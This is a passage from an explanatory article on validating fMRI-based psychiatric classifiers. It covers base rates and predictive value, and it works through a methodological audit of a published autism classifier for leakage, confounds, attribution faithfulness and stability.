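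Other disorders are a harder and more realistic test than healthy controls, because clinicians rarely have to decide between autism and perfect health. The 16-connection score separated people with schizophrenia from their controls with an AUC of 0.65, but it barely separated people with ADHD from theirs (0.57) and did not separate people with depression (0.48). Yahata and colleagues suggest that autism and schizophrenia share some biology. Medication could also contribute to the schizophrenia result, because 18 of the 74 autistic participants in the training data took antipsychotics, the main treatment for schizophrenia.

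The later classifier gave a similar result. It labelled 76% of autistic people as autistic, along with 56% of people with schizophrenia, 33% of people with depression and 25% of controls. In a clinic with equal numbers of autistic people and people with schizophrenia, it would classify about 60% of them correctly.

Imaging Technology News' *Researchers Study MRI Brain Scans to Determine Brain Function Across Mental Illnesses* (2026) describes a five-year project that will allow larger comparisons. The project will process more than 94,000 scans from 257 sites in the same way, covering eight psychiatric disorders.

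### Forecasting later illness

Predictive studies avoid one weakness of diagnostic studies, because researchers take the measurement before anyone knows the outcome. Leonardsen and colleagues took the dementia classifier whose LRP maps they had compared with a meta-analysis and applied it to people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom later developed dementia. The maps improved predictions of who would progress, compared with the classifier's score alone.

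This is better evidence of clinical value than another comparison of patients with controls, but it concerns prognosis and tests whole maps instead of a single region. LRP maps also reflect much ordinary anatomy, as the maps from their untrained network showed. Anyone claiming that such maps predict outcomes should therefore check whether they do so better than maps from an untrained network, and better than hippocampal volume, age and a memory test combined. If hippocampal volume predicts just as well, it is the better biomarker, because any hospital can measure it without the network.

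A marker of established illness may not work at the start of that illness, when doctors most need it. In *Resting-state functional connectivity-based biomarkers and functional MRI-based neurofeedback for psychiatric disorders*, Yamada, Hashimoto and colleagues (2017) describe a schizophrenia classifier trained on people who had been ill for an average of 13 years. It reached 70% accuracy in long-term patients at a US site, but 45%, no better than guessing, in people in their first episode. They suggest that different stages of the illness alter different connections, but years of medication could produce the same pattern.

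### Base rates

Most validation studies recruit about as many patients as controls. In ordinary use, far fewer people have the disorder, and that changes what a positive result means. The share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. If 3% of people have the disorder, 30 in every 1,000 have it and 970 don't.

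| Sensitivity and specificity | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% each | 29 | 19 | 60% |
| 70% each | 21 | 291 | 7% |

When 3% of people have the disorder, two in five positive results from an excellent test are wrong. For a test about as good as the outside results for autism, 93 in 100 are wrong. A negative result from the weaker test is right 98.7% of the time, but this adds little because 97% of people don't have the disorder.

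In a specialist clinic where 30% of the people referred have the disorder, 95% of positive results from the first test would be correct, compared with 50% from the second. A paper that proposes a diagnostic biomarker should therefore state where doctors would use it and calculate the predictive value for that setting.

### Whether a useful test needs a known mechanism

Many researchers would reasonably object that this asks too much. A doctor wants to know whether a test helps patients, and it may do so even if nobody understands why. A classifier's score can be a defined measurement if its developers freeze the weights and the processing. Combining many connections also gave far better results than any single connection could. A map can accurately show what a useful classifier relies on without matching textbook biology.

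Dropping the claim about mechanism increases the amount of testing needed, because nobody can work out in advance where the classifier will fail. Wu and Chen argue that imaging models of every type need external testing, calibration and evidence of clinical utility. Calibration means that among people given a 70% probability of the disorder, about 70% should have it. For a brain classifier, it would be reasonable to expect at least the following:

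- a frozen version, tested on consecutive referrals at hospitals that contributed no training data
- a comparison with what clinicians can already tell from an interview, age and simple tests
- a new check whenever a hospital changes its scanner or software
- a trial showing that patients do better when their doctors see the result

Such evidence would support using the score, but not calling the brightest region on its map a treatment target. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group gives an example from cardiology. After a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats strongly predict sudden death, so researchers tested three drugs that suppress them. The drugs reduced the extra beats but markedly increased mortality.

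To show that a connection is part of the mechanism, researchers have to change it and see whether symptoms change. Yamada and colleagues report an early attempt with neurofeedback, in which people try to alter a connection while watching a live signal from their own brain. Among seven people with mild depressive symptoms, the change in the connection correlated at 0.87 with the change in symptoms. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.98. Improving mood could also have changed the connection, rather than the other way around. A trial that gave some participants feedback from an unrelated connection would help to distinguish these explanations.

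## A worked audit of a published autism classifier

Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report 98.2% accuracy in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* and conclude that their classifier captured genuine neurobiological markers of autism. Their paper is good for practising the checks because they describe their methods in enough detail to show which checks they ran. An earlier preprint, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024), has some details that are not in the published version.

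### How the classifier works

The researchers used ABIDE I, the first release of the public autism collection. They removed everyone whose head movement averaged more than 0.2 mm, which left 408 autistic people and 476 controls from 17 sites. Their atlas has 116 regions, so each person had 6,670 connections. They then built the classifier in three steps:

1. They reduced the 6,670 connections to 1,000 with a procedure named SVM-RFE. It trains a linear classifier to separate autistic people from controls, drops the connections with the smallest weights, and repeats.
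2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. It squeezed the 1,000 connections into 500 numbers and then into 100. This step didn't use the diagnoses.
3. They added a final layer that outputs a diagnosis, trained the whole network on the diagnoses, and measured its accuracy with five-fold cross-validation.

They repeated this on four versions of the data, each from a different standard preprocessing pipeline.

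| Pipeline | Accuracy | Included in the maps |
|---|---|---|
| DPARSF | 98.2% | Yes |
| CPAC | 97.6% | Yes |
| CCS | 97.2% | Yes |
| NIAK | 93.1% | No |

The researchers compared seven attribution methods using ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to choose one for their analysis. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the connections that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP were close behind, while LIME did little better than removing connections at random. The researchers then used Integrated Gradients to list the 12 most important regions for each of three pipelines. The calcarine sulcus, where the primary visual cortex lies, ranked first in all three.

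### The case for genuine biology

The strongest support comes from brain tissue. In *Broad transcriptomic dysregulation occurs across the cerebral cortex in ASD*, Gandal, Haney and colleagues (2022) measured gene activity in post-mortem tissue from 11 areas of the cortex, in 49 autistic people and 54 controls. Activity differed across the whole cortex, but the differences were largest in Brodmann area 17, the primary visual cortex, which was the only area where they were significantly larger than in the cortex overall. This study measured tissue rather than brain scans, so a scanner artefact can't explain both results.

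The match extends slightly beyond the visual cortex. Areas of the cortex normally differ in gene activity, and Gandal and colleagues found that these differences were smaller in autism. The effect was strongest in area 17 and in areas 39 and 40, which include the angular gyrus. The angular gyrus also appears in all three classifier lists, though not always on the same side. Vidya and colleagues cite other studies that link autism to unusual motion perception and unusual rhythms in the visual cortex. Sensory differences are also among the diagnostic criteria for autism, so a role for the visual cortex is plausible.

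Two simple artefacts, site and movement, look unlikely to explain the accuracy. Someone who knew only each participant's site, and guessed whichever group was larger there, would classify 499 of the 884 people correctly (56%). Accuracy rose from 91% to 98.2% when the researchers removed the people who moved most. If the classifier had mainly detected movement, its accuracy should have fallen.

The researchers also acknowledge that the sample was 85% male, that they tested no other dataset, and that they don't know whether the important connections are stronger or weaker in autism. They call the findings preliminary until someone validates them in more representative data. In the slides for *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis*, they add that without data from people with other conditions, such as ADHD, they might be building a classifier of neurodiversity in general. Rohit Shankar, one of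 the researchers, says in a University of Plymouth news article that "these are early prototypes which require further validation and research".

### Where the 98.2% comes from

The most important question is whether Vidya and colleagues used the test participants' data to choose the 1,000 connections, and the paper alone can't answer it. They describe SVM-RFE before they describe the folds, and they never say that they repeated it inside each training set. If they ran it once on everyone, the accuracy is inflated. But methods sections often simplify the order of the steps, so they may not have made this mistake. They name a public repository that holds the full pipeline, and the code there should settle the question, as it did when Miller and colleagues examined a genetic classifier.

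The circumstantial evidence suggests leakage. A classifier trained on pure noise with almost the same dimensions reaches about 93% accuracy when the feature selection leaks, while autism classifiers reach roughly 70% under stricter evaluation. *Deep Learning Approach for Classification and Interpretation of Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a similar two-layer network, also pretrained as an autoencoder, that was about 75% accurate on the same collection. Vidya and colleagues note that earlier deep networks peaked at 66.8% when given connectivity features directly. A rise from 67% to 98% would be extraordinary, even though good feature selection can legitimately improve a classifier.

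Leakage could explain part of the accuracy gained by removing people who moved during scanning, because leaky selection inflates accuracy more in smaller samples. In the noise example, cutting the sample from the original 1,112 people to 884 raises the spurious accuracy from about 90% to 93%. The observed gain was 7 points, so cleaner data may well have contributed too.

The training curves can't rule out this kind of leakage. The researchers present them as evidence against overfitting because the error fell steadily in both the training and validation participants. But if everyone's data influenced the selection, including the validation participants' data, the validation error would fall in the same way.

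Some confounds also haven't been ruled out. The movement filter removed 24% of the autistic participants and 17% of the controls, so movement was related to diagnosis in the original sample. The remaining participants in the two groups could still differ in movement below the 0.2 mm limit. The researchers don't report movement, age or sex for each group after filtering.

Whether participants had their eyes open matters especially for this finding, because it affects visual cortex connectivity. Some ABIDE sites asked participants to keep their eyes open and others asked them to close them. The site counts limit how much this difference in instructions could matter, but they don't rule out differences within a site, for example if more autistic participants closed their eyes when asked to keep them open. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce this kind of map.

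### What ROAR shows about the map

ROAR tests the data rather than the classifier, and if the feature selection leaked, even a good result may reflect nothing but noise.

Suppose the 1,000 connections are the pure noise from the earlier example, and an attribution method ranks them by how much they differ between the groups by chance. These are the accuracies that cross-validation would give after removing some of the connections and retraining the classifier.

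| Connections removed | Highest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| 10% | 89% | 92% |
| 30% | 82% | 89% |
| 50% | 76% | 85% |

The method clearly outperforms random removal, although none of the connections is related to the diagnosis. The ROAR curves are therefore not evidence that the map is valid until someone has ruled out leakage.

The ranking of the seven methods is also uncertain, because the top four were close together and, as Vidya and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR is sensitive to variation between training runs. A few repeats with new seeds could change which method comes first. They suggest that LIME did badly because altering single connections disrupts patterns that span the whole brain. A simpler explanation is that LIME had to estimate 1,000 coefficients for each person, which requires many altered copies of the input, and they don't state how many they used.

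The paper also doesn't state the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which could matter a great deal. For example, two connections could have the same weight in the classifier and the same group difference of 0.1, but average strengths in controls of 1.2 and 0.2.

| Baseline | First connection, average patient | Second connection, average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.3 × weight | 0.3 × weight |
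| Average control | 0.1 × weight | 0.1 × weight |

With a baseline of zero, the first connection looks more than four times as important only because it is strong in everyone. The left and right visual cortex are one of the most strongly correlated pairs of regions in the resting brain. If the researchers used zero, as many people do by default, the calcarine sulcus could have ranked first partly for this reason. Rerunning Integrated Gradients with the average control as the baseline would show whether the choice of baseline contributed to its rank.

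The direct test of faithfulness is occlusion, which the researchers didn't report. They could replace the value of every connection that involves a visual region with its average in the training controls, then measure how far the trained network's scores for autistic participants fall. By the paper's labels, ten of the 116 regions are visual, so they should compare this drop with the drop from occluding random sets of ten regions that take part in about as many of the 1,000 connections.

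### The three lists of regions

Vidya and colleagues treat the agreement between pipelines as strong evidence. The three lists have 36 entries but only 27 different regions.

| Appears in | Regions |
|---|---|
| All three lists | Left calcarine, right calcarine, right cuneus, right superior occipital |
| Two lists | Left angular |
| One list | 22 others, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, thalamus, insula and cerebellum |

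Three independent random lists of 12 regions would share 0.13 regions on average, and would share four or more about twice in a million tries. So the agreement about the visual cortex certainly isn't a chance overlap between three independent lists.

But the lists aren't independent, because all three pipelines processed the same 884 people. If the autistic participants in this sample happened to have weaker visual connections than the controls, all three versions of the data would show that chance difference. If a connection's values under two pipelines correlate at 0.8 across people, the chance part of its group difference also correlates at 0.8. The comparison shows that no single pipeline created the visual finding, but it doesn't replicate the finding in new people.

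The four shared regions are close together and strongly connected to one another, so they also aren't four separate successes. According to the preprint, a region's score was the number of times it appeared among the top connections, multiplied by its highest weight. A single strong connection between the left and right calcarine regions would therefore raise both regions' scores.

Outside the visual cortex, the map depends heavily on the pipeline. The researchers say that the pipelines agree about the angular gyrus, but one list includes the right angular gyrus and the other two include the left, one of them in twelfth place. They left NIAK out of this analysis because of its lower accuracy, but 93.1% is still very accurate by the standards of the field, and its list would have been a useful fourth test.

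The paper does not compare maps across random seeds, separate halves of the sample or architectures. The researchers do report a spread in accuracy of 1.2 percentage points between folds, but this does not measure how much the maps vary.

These tests would take little computing time. Training, cross-validation and the whole ROAR analysis took about two hours on an ordinary desktop computer. ROAR compared seven methods at 13 levels of removal, which means at least 91 retrainings, so each can't have taken much more than a minute on average. Running ten seeds for each pipeline would take an afternoon at most. To find out how much agreement to expect by chance, the researchers could shuffle the diagnoses, use the same shuffle for all three pipelines, repeat everything including SVM-RFE, and count the shared regions. A hundred shuffles might take a few days, depending on the speed of the feature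 selection.

### How much the literature match is worth

The paper's labels place ten of the atlas's 116 regions at least partly in area 17, which had the strongest result in the tissue study. This labeling is generous because the superior and middle occipital gyri lie mainly in areas 18 and 19, though the calcarine sulcus is a clear match. A region chosen at random would match area 17 about 9% of the time. If the researchers had used the tissue study to predict the visual cortex in advance, the match would be moderately good evidence.

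They don't report any such prediction. Their introduction also names the frontal cortex, temporal cortex, amygdala and cerebellum as areas implicated in autism, and these cover 68 of the 116 regions. They could have listed supporting studies for a map with any of these areas at the top.

The study by Gandal and colleagues also supports some of the paper's claims less than Vidya and colleagues suggest. They describe it as genetic evidence for areas 17 and 18, but its tissue samples didn't include area 18. It measured gene activity, which doesn't by itself identify inherited causes. Groups of genes whose activity changed across the whole cortex were linked to inherited risk, but groups whose changes varied by region, including those most altered in area 17, showed no significant link. Area 17 also has the highest density of nerve cells, and the size of several of the changes followed cell density.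 It may stand out because of this density rather than because autism starts there or affects vision most.

The wider tissue literature isn't settled either. *Transcriptomic Convergence in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kurmashev, 2026) reviewed 43 post-mortem studies and found no single pattern of gene activity across all of them. The most consistent result was reduced activity of genes for nerve cells and synapses, with increased activity of immune-related genes.

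As further support, Vidya and colleagues cite twin research that found weaker connectivity between the brainstem and the cuneus in autism, but their reference is to a paper about face expression, theory of mind and the sense of self. The study that fits their description is *Reduced brain connectivity along the autism spectrum controlled for familial confounding*, which compared twins within 87 pairs, a design that controls for much of their shared background. Only 24 of the 174 twins had clinical autism, and the researchers used diffusion imaging to measure the brain's physical wiring rather than correlations in activity. The atlas that Vidya and colleagues used doesn't include the brainstem, so their classifier had no data on this connection, and their map can agree with the twin result only in that both involve the cuneus.

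All of these comparisons are easier to pass because the map doesn't show whether connections are weaker or stronger in autism. If it had shown weaker visual connections, a study that found stronger ones would have counted against it, but without a direction, either result looks like support. The researchers can add the direction without new scans by reporting the average strength of each important connection in autistic people and in controls.

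### Testing the finding in new people

The paper names important regions, but it doesn't define a measurement that another group could take, such as the strength of one connection. Once the researchers have defined such a measurement, they could test it and the frozen classifier on ABIDE II, a later public collection. They would first need to remove anyone who also took part in ABIDE I. Adding people with ADHD from another public collection would show whether the score is specific to autism.

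No independent replication or published comment on the paper seems to have appeared. Gupta, Aly and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, describe a follow-up that uses a different network and three attribution methods. The follow-up doesn't test the original classifier, so it can't confirm it.

None of these gaps shows that the visual cortex finding is false. Leaky feature selection would exaggerate real differences along with accidental ones, so the same regions could still rank highest after correction. But if accuracy drops sharply when SVM-RFE is run inside the folds, the researchers will need to make new maps from the corrected classifier before running the later tests.

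| Check | What the paper shows | What is missing | Cheapest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 98.2% in five-fold cross-validation | Whether SVM-RFE used the test participants | Read the code, then rerun with SVM-RFE inside each training set |
| Confounds | Higher accuracy after removing people who moved | Movement, age, sex and eye status by group | Predict the diagnosis from these variables alone, then hold out whole sites |
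| Faithfulness | Integrated Gradients did best on ROAR | The baseline, and any test of the original network | Use the average control as the baseline, then occlude the visual connections |
| Stability | Four visual regions shared by three pipelines | Maps from other seeds and separate groups of people | Train ten seeds per pipeline, then compare random halves of the sample |
| Biological agreement | A match with gene activity in area 17 | A null test and the direction of change | Report the group averages, then repeat the analysis with shuffled diagnoses |
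| Biomarker validity | Named regions | A defined measurement and a test in new people | Freeze one measurement and test it in ABIDE II |
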